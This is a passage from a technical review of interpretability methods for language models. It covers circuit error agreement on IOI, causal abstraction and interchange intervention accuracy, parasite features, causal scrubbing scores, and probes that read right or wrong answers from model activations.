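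On IOI, ablation flips narrow errors far more often than equally narrow right answers. If it only added noise to the margin between the two names, equally likely to push it up or down, an error with a margin of −0.5 would flip as often as a right answer with a margin of +0.5. Ablation must therefore be pushing close prompts towards the right name. It can't be doing so on every prompt, because the circuit's average margin is slightly lower than the model's. The most likely explanation is that the circuit leaves out influences that pull the margin down on particular prompts, so narrow errors become right answers while narrow right answers stay right.

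### Attempts to recover the errors

If a search drops connections because errors are rare, giving errors more weight might help. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ACDC on IOI, both by giving the existing errors half the total weight and by searching on a new set of 500 errors and 500 right answers. They also tried a correction at the output for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions, adding a fixed amount to the logit of each answer letter.

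| Change | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| IOI: half of the weight on errors | 98.7% → 91.0% | 9.3% → 37.0% |
| IOI: equal numbers of errors and right answers | 98.7% → 91.4% | 9.3% → 44.2% |
| ARC challenge: correction for each letter | 59.3% → 70.3% | 38.5% → 62.8% |

The percentages understate the loss on IOI, because the model's right answers are far more common than its errors. At these rates, reweighting would make the circuit reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors per 100,000 prompts, but about 7,600 fewer of its right answers. The new circuit therefore describes GPT-2 small's behaviour on the task much less accurately than the original.

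Zhang and colleagues tested the correction for each letter on 169 questions they had set aside, and it improved both kinds of agreement. This suggests that the circuit had lost some of the model's general preferences among the letters. But the correction is added to the circuit's output and doesn't identify the parts of the network that produce those preferences.

They also calculated replacement values from prompts that the model had answered wrongly. This raised error agreement on IOI, but so did adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name, which recovered at least as many errors and lost about as many right answers. Such a constant contains no information about why the model fails on one prompt and not another. Adjusting a circuit until it errs as often as the model has the same weakness, and it did not reliably recover the model's particular errors.

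### Repairing the IOI circuit

The remaining option is to put back the parts of the network that cause the errors. Zhang and colleagues started from the 26-head circuit and considered adding any of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at any of 25 kinds of position, such as the last token or the second mention of the repeated name. This gave them 3,574 possible additions.

They couldn't test every combination, so they used gradients to estimate which additions would help most. At each step, they tested the four most promising additions singly and in pairs, along with larger groups of up to 16, and kept the group with the best score. The score rewarded agreement with the model's errors. It penalized size and any loss beyond half a percentage point in agreement on the model's correct answers. They then removed unnecessary additions. They ran the search on 42,584 prompts, including 463 that the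 model got wrong, and used a separate set to guide the final choice.

The repaired circuit has 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The circuit therefore reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, a far better trade-off than reweighting offers. A single agreement score for all prompts would have risen only from 98.6% to 98.7%.

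Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. A larger circuit resembles the full model more closely whatever it contains, so Zhang and colleagues added random heads and positions with the same structure. These circuits reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%, so size alone accounts for perhaps a quarter of the improvement. For the second control, they biased the original circuit towards the repeated name until its correct agreement matched that of the repaired circuit. The biased circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

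The repair also works when values from another prompt replace the averages. Agreement on the model's errors then rises from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on its correct answers rises from 91.4% to 97.7%. The additions seem to supply something the original circuit also needed for correct answers.

The repair has two drawbacks. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow. The repaired circuit is also harder to understand because it has 89 combinations of head and position instead of 26.

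### How the missing parts cause errors

Zhang and colleagues then examined how the additions produce the 137 recovered errors. They found two routes, both through heads already in the circuit.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions whose keys best match the query. In IOI, the inhibition heads change the queries of the name-copying heads so that the name-copying heads attend less to the repeated name.

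One route to the wrong answer starts with the object in the sentence. For "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the original circuit predicts "Sara", but GPT-2 small and the repaired circuit predict "Courtney". The added heads pass on information about the object, which changes what the inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". The inhibition heads then steer the name-copying heads towards "Courtney" instead of away from it. When Zhang and colleagues patched only this changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

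To check that the object matters, they gave the added heads information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object and left everything else unchanged. The circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the output of the inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the inhibition heads, but on the other 39 prompts it must have some other path to the output. The experiment doesn't show what about a bone misleads the model.

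The other route begins at the right name. Five heads in the first layer and later MLPs change how the network represents that name, and therefore its key. As a result, the heads that copy names attend to it less, and the heads that lower a name's logit attend to it more. In one example, both changes favour the wrong name, "Vanessa", over "Katie". Patching the changed keys at the right name's position into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching keys at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either route alone is enough to reproduce the error on at least 18 prompts.

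The object has no role in the three-step algorithm for IOI or in the usual description of the circuit. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi had found from behaviour alone that the object matters. GPT-2 small's failure rate ranged from 0% to 16.2% across the seven objects other than "the keys", while the choice among four sentence templates made no significant difference. They counted any word other than the right name as a failure, so many of their failures may be of a different kind. Still, both results suggest that researchers should not treat the objects as interchangeable.

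Together, these experiments are good evidence that the original circuit lacks parts of the mechanism behind GPT-2 small's errors. But the repaired circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and the two routes describe only errors that the search recovered. Zhang and colleagues repaired one circuit on one task, and don't claim that the same mechanisms occur elsewhere.

### Could the ablation be responsible?

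An error can also disappear because of how the circuit is tested. Ablation replaces the signals that the circuit's heads receive from outside it, so a circuit might contain everything that matters for an error and still fail to reproduce it.

A month later, members of the same group studied this problem in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They compared pairs of circuits of equal size to test whether the one with the lower KL divergence also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts. Among circuits that automated methods had found in ordinary language models, the one with the lower divergence gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, when outputs were replaced with values from another prompt. In that setting, the loss from choosing the circuit with the lower divergence was small on average, at about one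 or two percentage points. Replacing outputs with zero made wrong choices more common and often increased the loss.

Geng and colleagues then took 100 of these wrong preferences and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 cases, the score switched to the better circuit. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success more likely, but they counted a restoration only if it also worked on new prompts.

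This is good evidence that altered inputs can distort a comparison between circuits. It also calls for caution about any single figure for error agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured error agreement under ablation too, and it varied from 10.0% to 40.6% for the same 26 heads. The evidence casts less doubt on their general finding on IOI, because every circuit had a large gap under all three kinds of replacement. The distinction between a disturbed input and a missing part also depends partly on definition, since a signal that has to be restored before the circuit can give the model's answer could reasonably count as part of the mechanism.

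The follow-up does not separately test whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. On most tasks, Geng and colleagues count how often a circuit gives the model's answer, whether right or wrong, and combine both cases in one score. The published IOI circuit scores 99.00% on their 100 test prompts. If GPT-2 small errs on these prompts about as often as on Zhang and colleagues', it would make only one error, and the circuit could fail to reproduce that error and still score 99%. The published docstring circuit scores 34.00%, and several automated methods found circuits of the same size that scored slightly higher on average. In other tests of the docstring task, the model is right on most prompts, so the published circuit can't be reproducing even the right answers well.

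No independent group appears to have published a reply or a replication by early December 2026.

### What to report, and when it is possible

Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts once, by whether the full model answers them correctly, and using the same division for every circuit and ablation. Researchers should then report both kinds of agreement over a range of circuit sizes, with the number of prompts in each group. Results at a single size can mislead, because a gap between the two kinds of agreement may close at another size, either because error agreement improves or because correct agreement worsens.

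For tasks with more than two candidates, they also suggest measuring the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives any wrong answer. If a circuit has an error agreement of 40% but is wrong on 90% of the model's errors, it reproduces the model's difficulty with those prompts but often not its choice of wrong answer. If it is wrong on only 45%, it solves more than half of the prompts that the model fails.

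They regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Wu and colleagues explain that a circuit may compute a very different function from the model and still give the same answer on a particular input. This is especially likely when there are only two names to choose from. The patching experiments on the repaired circuit are stronger evidence than its error agreement, because they show where the wrong answer comes from.

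The test also requires errors, and models make few or none on many standard tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because earlier work had found that GPT-2 small was right every time, which would make error agreement undefined. They also left out MIB's addition and multiple-choice tasks, where the test sets contained only seven and five errors, respectively. If a circuit reproduced four of seven errors, the 95% confidence interval for its error agreement would run from about 18% to 90%.

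Generating more prompts helps if the model makes any mistakes. At 99% accuracy, about 20,000 prompts yield 200 errors, enough to estimate error agreement to within about seven percentage points. Generating that many prompts is easy for IOI, where a template can produce any number of sentences, but not for a task that uses a fixed set of exam questions.

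## What can causal abstraction say about a network that only partly follows an algorithm?

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction investigates what they compute by comparing the network with an algorithm that a researcher has written. The comparison is harder to interpret when the network makes mistakes, because the algorithm usually makes none. A poor match can then mean either that the network works in some other way or that it follows the algorithm unreliably.

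### Swapping one variable

The addition algorithm that Mueller and colleagues test in MIB has a variable called the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 = 42 and 0 for 30 + 47 = 77.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one prompt, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another prompt, the source. If the base is 17 + 25 and the carry comes from 30 + 47, where it is 0, the answer changes from 42 to 32. The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by copying the activations thought to store the carry from the source run into the base run. If the network now answers 32, this supports the hypothesis. An answer of 77 would suggest that the copied activations hold the whole sum, and 42 that they have no effect on the carry.

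Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 100% means the network's output matched the algorithm's after every swap tested.

Before making a swap, the researcher has to know where the network stores the variable. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the location. It looks for a small number of directions, k, in the network's internal state and swaps only the state's values along those directions:

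new state = h(base) + Rᵀ(R h(source) − R h(base))

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer and token position, and R is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying h by R gives k numbers. The formula replaces those numbers with the source's and leaves the rest of h unchanged. DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them, keeping the network's weights fixed, to bring the network's output after a swap as close as possible to the algorithm's. The researcher measures IIA on prompt pairs that DAS did not train on.

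DAS uses the algorithm's answers as its training targets. If the algorithm is always correct, the search favors any direction that makes the network answer correctly, even if the network doesn't normally use it.

### How errors limit the score

Exact causal abstraction allows no errors. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that their definition requires the algorithm and the network to give the same output on every input. If the base and the source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer has to match the algorithm's.

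Most researchers use IIA instead, which allows for a partial match, but the network's errors still limit the score. Suppose the variable is the answer itself, and the researcher copies the network's entire final state from the source run. The network will then give whatever answer it gave to the source prompt, while the algorithm gives the right one. They match only if the network answered the source prompt correctly, so

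IIA for the answer = accuracy on the source prompts

Gemma-2 2B solves 65% of MIB's additions. If the problems it gets wrong weren't filtered out, its IIA for the answer would be about 65%, even though its final state completely determines its output. Errors also lower the score for a variable inside the calculation. If the network failed to compute the carry in the source prompt, copying the right activations transfers a 0 where the algorithm has a 1, and the swap counts as a failure even though the researcher correctly found where the network stores the carry.

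IIA can exceed this ceiling because a learned swap can push a network towards correct answers that it would not have given by itself. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map, the kind used in DAS, sometimes had an IIA above the network's accuracy. They suggest that the map may have learned part of the task, which makes such a high IIA a warning sign.

### The carry variable in MIB

Mueller and colleagues filtered out wrong answers, so the highest possible score in their test is 100%, but the scores for the carry were still low. The table shows the IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Besides DAS, they tried selecting from ready-made sets of dimensions: individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into more interpretable parts.

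| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |

Llama solves 96% of the additions, so low competence can't be the main reason for its score. DAS can also find some variables in these models. On the easier science questions, its IIA for the position of the right answer in the list was 88% in Gemma and 84% in Llama at the best layer.

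The results are therefore evidence against a simple mechanism in which one place in the network holds a carry and later layers add it to the tens digits. They do not rule out a carry in some other form. Mueller and colleagues searched one layer at a time, at a few hand-picked token positions, so they could have missed a carry spread over several positions. The comparison between the two models is also uncertain, because Gemma splits numbers into single digits.

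The filter guarantees that the network can solve 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, but not that it can combine the digits of the first problem with the carry from the second to get 32. A network that reaches 42 without using the textbook method may have no single number that a researcher could change to produce 32.

An IIA of 65% also does not mean that the network follows the algorithm on 65% of prompts, because each swap involves two prompts. If the network followed the algorithm on 81% of prompts, and a swap worked only when both of its prompts were in that group, the IIA would be about 65% (0.81 × 0.81). But the IIA could also be 65% if no consistent group of prompts explained which swaps worked.

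The score also needs a baseline, which depends on how the pairs of prompts are chosen. If a researcher draws pairs of additions at random, the two carries are equal about half the time, and swapping them then leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged. On correctly answered prompts, a swap that had no effect on the network would therefore have an IIA of about 50%. If the two carries always differed, its IIA would be 0%. Mueller and colleagues chose their pairs to tell the algorithm's variables apart, so 50% is not the right baseline for their results.

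### Different algorithms for different inputs

When an algorithm matches a network only partly, researchers can let the algorithm vary with the input. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a 70% success rate means that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier work had looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm matched perfectly, but a single failed swap broke the match. Pîslar and colleagues combine several algorithms and let the researcher choose how many failures to accept.

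In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could perfectly add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then tested algorithms that each described a different stage of the calculation. Some described the network as still holding the three numbers separately, others as having added two of them, and the last as having added all three.

DAS could locate each separate number up to layer 4. By layer 11, it could locate only the full sum. Between those layers, no informative algorithm matched completely, though X + Y had a higher IIA than the other two partial sums. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes Y it can use X but not Z.

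The algorithm with the full sum had a perfect IIA in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, because it specifies only that the network gets the right answer, not how. Its perfect score depends on the network's perfect accuracy. If the network had been wrong on a third of the prompts, even the trivial model would have failed on many swaps.

To combine the algorithms, Pîslar and colleagues first recorded which swaps worked for each pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they ranked the inputs by how often their swaps succeeded and added them to a group one by one, stopping before the group's IIA fell below a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest group to its algorithm, then repeated the process with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs left over at the end to the trivial model.

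The strength of an explanation here means the share of inputs assigned to an informative algorithm. A researcher can always raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, but the explanation then covers less of the network's behaviour.

In layer 7, combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms did when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. The results were clearer on a second task, in which another fine-tuned GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". The candidate algorithms included evaluating the expression from the inside out and rewriting it in an equivalent form first. In one comparison at a required IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%.

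When the required IIA was only 80%, each algorithm by itself covered all 64 inputs. A researcher who accepted 80% could therefore conclude that any one of them explained the whole task. Chance agreement makes 80% easier to reach because the output can only be true or false.

Neither network made any errors, so these experiments test whether a network mixes correct procedures. All the candidate algorithms give the right answer, so none could explain a wrong one. But the method doesn't require correct algorithms. A researcher could add one that omits the carry and assign it the prompts on which a network makes that mistake, such as answering 32 to 17 + 25. Swapping in a carry from a correctly solved sum should then change that answer to 42.

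Such an explanation would need testing on new prompts. Pîslar and colleagues choose the groups of inputs using the same swaps that determine each group's IIA, which tends to raise the scores. Their method also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule for predicting which algorithm the network will use on a new input. With enough faulty algorithms to choose from, a researcher could describe almost any set of errors after the fact.

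### When a random network passes the test

A flexible enough search has the opposite problem, and can find an algorithm in a network that doesn't implement it. DAS looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, which can bend and rearrange the network's states as long as every step is reversible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on these maps, any algorithm for a task can match any network that meets five conditions:

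- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- From every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The proof therefore does not cover a partly competent network. The last condition is necessary because a map must be reversible. The test translates the network's state into new coordinates, swaps some of them and translates the result back. If it swaps nothing, it recovers the original state, so no map can correct the network's ordinary mistakes.

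Swaps between different prompts constrain the map much less. They usually create combinations of coordinates that no ordinary prompt produces, and the map can translate each of these into any state, including one that leads to the algorithm's answer. The proof builds a map of this kind, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting.

In experiments, such maps also matched an algorithm to networks that do not solve the task. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), and the networks were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening pair of names. The map was a reversible neural network trained on a million swaps. It reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size, which had learned nothing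 about language.

The theorem and the experiments are probably compatible because IIA measures what happens after a swap. A random network fails once the test includes its answers without a swap, but those answers have little influence on IIA. Reporting the accuracy of those answers alongside IIA would make this failure obvious.

Ranking the models by IIA alone was also misleading. The two smallest models never learned IOI, and their IIA was lower after training than before, which would suggest that the random networks followed the algorithm more closely than the trained ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training made information about the sentence harder for the map to extract.

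In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on a random 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. This suggests that the non-linear map had memorized how to produce particular names from the random network.

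Restricting the search to linear maps also helps. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds, and other research has found information that networks store non-linearly.

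They also tested the maps on small networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". One network learned to compute the two parts of the first formula, and another learned to compute the two parts of the second. With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored almost 100% at the relevant layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

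An algorithm that a network was not trained to use can still have an IIA of 65% to 75%, which is a reason for caution about partial matches. This result doesn't apply directly to MIB's 65% for the carry, because a true-or-false task is much easier to match by chance than a two-digit sum.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable. One direction separates the prompts by some property, such as whether an addition has a carry, and the other changes the output, for example by adding ten. The search learns to use a difference along the first direction to move the network's state along the second.

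They illustrate this with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, with a value of −1 or +1, but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. Now suppose DAS chooses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

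If the base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, the neuron's values differ by 2. The chosen direction lies at 45 degrees to both original directions, so swapping the value along it raises the values along both by 1. The value along the verb direction changes even though both subjects are singular, and the model may now write "are" instead of "is". A researcher would see that changing the subject's gender changed the verb, although the original model never uses gender in this way.

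Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever both directions exist and the two groups of prompts are far enough apart. A version of the proof with stricter conditions covers the rotations used in standard DAS. Their experiments used a slightly more flexible map that rotates the state and then stretches or skews two of its dimensions.

With this map, they made gender appear to control the verb in Pythia-1B, and could control the carry in Llama-3.1 8B much better than with rotations alone. They then examined the two dimensions the map had found for the carry. One diagonal separated prompts with a carry from those without, but moving along the other diagonal was what raised or lowered the answer by ten. When they applied the same analysis to ordinary subject-verb agreement, a feature they expected to be genuine, prompts with singular and plural subjects lay in the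 regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

They also removed the two dimensions from the network. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions had almost no effect either. The two dimensions were enough to control the answer, but the network could add almost as well without them. As Sutter and colleagues note, other components might have compensated for the removal, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network barely uses these dimensions to add.

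It is harder to tell whether the carry result is spurious than it is for the gender example. A carry should change a sum by ten, so the two directions are conceptually related. The argument depends on whether the network normally connects them, and Sutter and colleagues do not fully formalize causal independence. But they also linked the carry direction to changes other than ten, which no addition algorithm would do. This supports their view that the map created the link.

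This matters especially for a partly competent network. Suppose it detects that 17 + 25 requires a carry but fails to use that information, and answers 32. A map that joins the two directions could make the detected carry change the answer, giving a high IIA. The network would then appear to contain a working step, even though it made its mistake because that connection was missing. Filtering out wrong answers would not prevent this, because the map could learn to join the directions on prompts the network solves by another route. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps only on pairs that the models had answered correctly.

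A network may use a carry even if the IIA for it is low, and a higher IIA from a more flexible map does not show that the network uses one. A better test would use the network's errors. If a set of activations holds the carry that the network uses, those activations should differ on prompts where the network overlooks the carry, and inserting the right value should correct those answers. Removing the activations should also cause errors on sums that the network normally gets right.

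### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a network without learning a map. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what information each carries, then replaces everything else with activations from other prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that one component matters only because it represents whether there is a carry. For 17 + 25, the researcher replaces that component's output with its output on another sum that has a carry, such as 38 + 54. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive outputs from randomly chosen sums. In a longer calculation, the researcher repeats this at every step, choosing prompts that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

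Researchers often score the result by how much of the network's performance survives. They measure performance by the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A common score is

recovered loss = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss)

where the shuffled loss compares the network's outputs with randomly reassigned right answers. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if the scrubbed network does no better than the shuffled baseline.

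As with activation patching, the denominator becomes small when the model performs poorly. Suppose a network must choose between the sum with a carry and the sum without one. Each is right half the time, and the network always gives its choice a probability of 90%. The shuffled loss is then 1.20. The table shows the recovered loss for four possible results of scrubbing.

| After scrubbing, the network is | If it was right on 99% of prompts (loss 0.13) | If it was right on 65% of prompts (loss 0.87) |
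|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Equally accurate, but wrong on different prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Undecided on every prompt (50% for each answer) | 47% | 155% |
| Right on every prompt | 102% | 333% |

For the less accurate network, a hypothesis whose scrubbed version has no preference scores 155%. The original network's confident errors raise its loss so much that having no preference gives a lower loss. If the original network were right on fewer than half of the prompts, its loss would be higher than the shuffled loss, making the denominator negative. Scrubbed networks that did better than the baseline would then get negative scores.

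A score of 100% can also be misleading. Suppose the component determines whether the network adds the carry, but holds the wrong value on 35% of prompts. Scrubbing replaces its output with the output from another prompt that should have the same carry, and that output is also wrong 35% of the time. The average loss stays the same, but the errors fall on different prompts. If the errors are independent and equally common with and without a carry, the scrubbed network gives the original network's answer on only 54.5% of prompts.

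The hypothesis correctly identifies an important component, but it assumes that the component's output depends only on the true carry. It leaves out whatever makes the network get the carry wrong on particular prompts. A researcher can detect this omission by calculating the loss against the network's own answers instead of the correct ones. In this example, the recovered loss then falls from 100% to 9%.

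## Do probes read what the model computed or what it should have computed?

Tests of causal abstraction change a network's activations and check what happens to its output. A probe is a classifier that reads the activations without changing them, for example to predict the answer to an addition problem. When the model errs, the meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on whether the researcher used the model's answer or the correct answer as the label.

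### One activation, two possible labels

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activations at one layer and token position, and gives each saved vector h a label. A linear probe computes a score for every possible label y,

score(y) = w(y) · h + b(y)

and predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w and b but leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts.

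Suppose the labels are the right answers and the model is right on 80 of 100 test prompts. If the activations contain only the answer the model is about to give, a probe that reads it perfectly will score 80%. The table compares this probe with three others for a task where the answer is a single digit.

| What the probe reads | Matches the right answer, all 100 prompts | Matches the right answer, 80 correct prompts | Matches the right answer, 20 errors | Matches the model's answer, 20 errors |
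|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The right answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The right answer, unreliably | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% or less |
| Neither (random guesses) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An overall probe score of 80% could mean that the activations contain the model's answer and nothing about the correct one, or that they contain a noisy version of the correct answer. A researcher can distinguish these cases only by using the 20 examples the model got wrong. If they discard those examples, a probe that reads the model's answer and a probe that reads the correct answer both score 100%.

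Nikankin and colleagues discarded the model's errors throughout their study. They trained a linear probe for each layer and token position of Llama3-8B to choose among 1,000 possible answers, and the probes were accurate only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. This is good evidence about where the answer appears when the model succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the same layers hold the wrong answer, the right answer or no clear answer when the model fails. Running the trained probes on the discarded prompts would be an easy way to find out, because the model's answer always matched the correct one in training, so the probes weren't trained to favour either.

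### Right answers behind wrong outputs

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems. They trained separate probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and the first digit of the correct answer from the activations at the equals sign. The model had answered half of the 800 prompts wrongly, so a probe that read only the model's answer would score 50% against the correct answers.

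In the last layers, the best probes for the digit the model output reached about 92% accuracy, and those for the right digit also exceeded 90%. To reach 90% overall, a probe for the right digit must have been correct on at least 80% of the prompts the model got wrong, even if it was correct on every prompt the model got right. The same activations therefore contained information about both digits.

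One of the successful probes projects the activations onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, with 36 degrees for each digit. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed in every layer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, since the probe may just have the wrong shape.

Sun and colleagues also used the probes to detect errors, by checking whether the two predicted digits differed. Most of their detectors were more than 90% accurate. They then applied a detector to the individual steps of word problems, where it flagged 178 real errors. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of these errors (11.8%). If it had firmly held the right answers but failed to state them, it should have corrected more.

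Probes can also read the right answer in some cases where the model almost never gives it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to a name, such as "KEY1 = [apple]", and ask for the word after a long stretch of filler. In one task, a second name has a competing word. In another, the prompt changes the word twice and asks for the original. The researchers trained a probe only on errors where the model answered with another of about 50 candidate words.

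| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 256 | 20% | 74% |
| Two names | 512 | 0% | 39% |
| One name, three words | 256 | 7% | 35% |
| One name, three words | 512 | 0% | 12% |

Random guessing would score about 2%, so the last layer contained some information about the right word in every setting. But the right word appears in the prompt, so the probe shows that the model had retrieved something about it. This is a weaker finding than showing that the model had worked out or remembered the right answer.

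In multiple-choice tests, the amount of information a model encodes but does not express in its answers depends heavily on the subject. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) compared models' accuracy with the accuracy of probes for the right option. The table gives the probes' lead in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
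|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Qwen answered 41.2% of the TruthfulQA questions wrongly. The probe scored 21.3 points higher than the model, so it was right on at least 52% of those errors. On ARC, the probe did no better than the model, so there is little sign of hidden right answers there.

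A probe can also outperform the model by learning patterns in a test's answers. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. A probe trained on the right answers could learn to favour that option without detecting any knowledge that the model had but didn't use. Park and colleagues found that most of their probes transferred poorly between tests, though some worked on tests that needed similar skills. This suggests that at least part of what the probes learned was specific to each test.

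The evidence for hidden facts is stronger when researchers compare the probe with the model's own probabilities. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) did this for three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe beat the best method based on output probabilities by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it and the researchers had to add it to the list. This shows that the model's activations could help recognize a right answer, which is easier than producing one.

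### Correct sums, wrong verdicts

A model can also compute the right answer and fail to use it in a later judgement. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four small models in *The Validation Gap*. Each prompt contained a word problem, such as one where Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, and a worked solution. The model had to say whether the solution was valid.

A faulty solution had an error in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), the final answer, or both ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The researchers generated prompts from eight templates and paired every faulty solution with a correct one. A model had to judge both solutions correctly to get credit for the pair.

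| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 41% |

All four models completed the equations themselves with 100% accuracy. They could add 5 and 8, but usually accepted 16 as the sum if the solution stated it twice.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits for detecting errors, keeping only pairs that the model had judged correctly. The circuits relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two stated results. These heads detect a mismatch between 16 and 13, but they miss the error when both results are 16. When the researchers replaced the attention patterns of a few of these heads with patterns from prompts where only the equation was wrong, all four models detected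 many more of the repeated errors. Because the researchers also multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three, the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not how strongly they normally do.

The circuits for computing the sum were mostly in higher layers. To find out when the sum becomes available, the researchers trained linear probes to read it from prompts that stated the same wrong result twice. The probes were nearly perfect in the upper layers, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B they failed in the middle layers, where the model compares the results. The model apparently makes this comparison before it has finished computing the sum.

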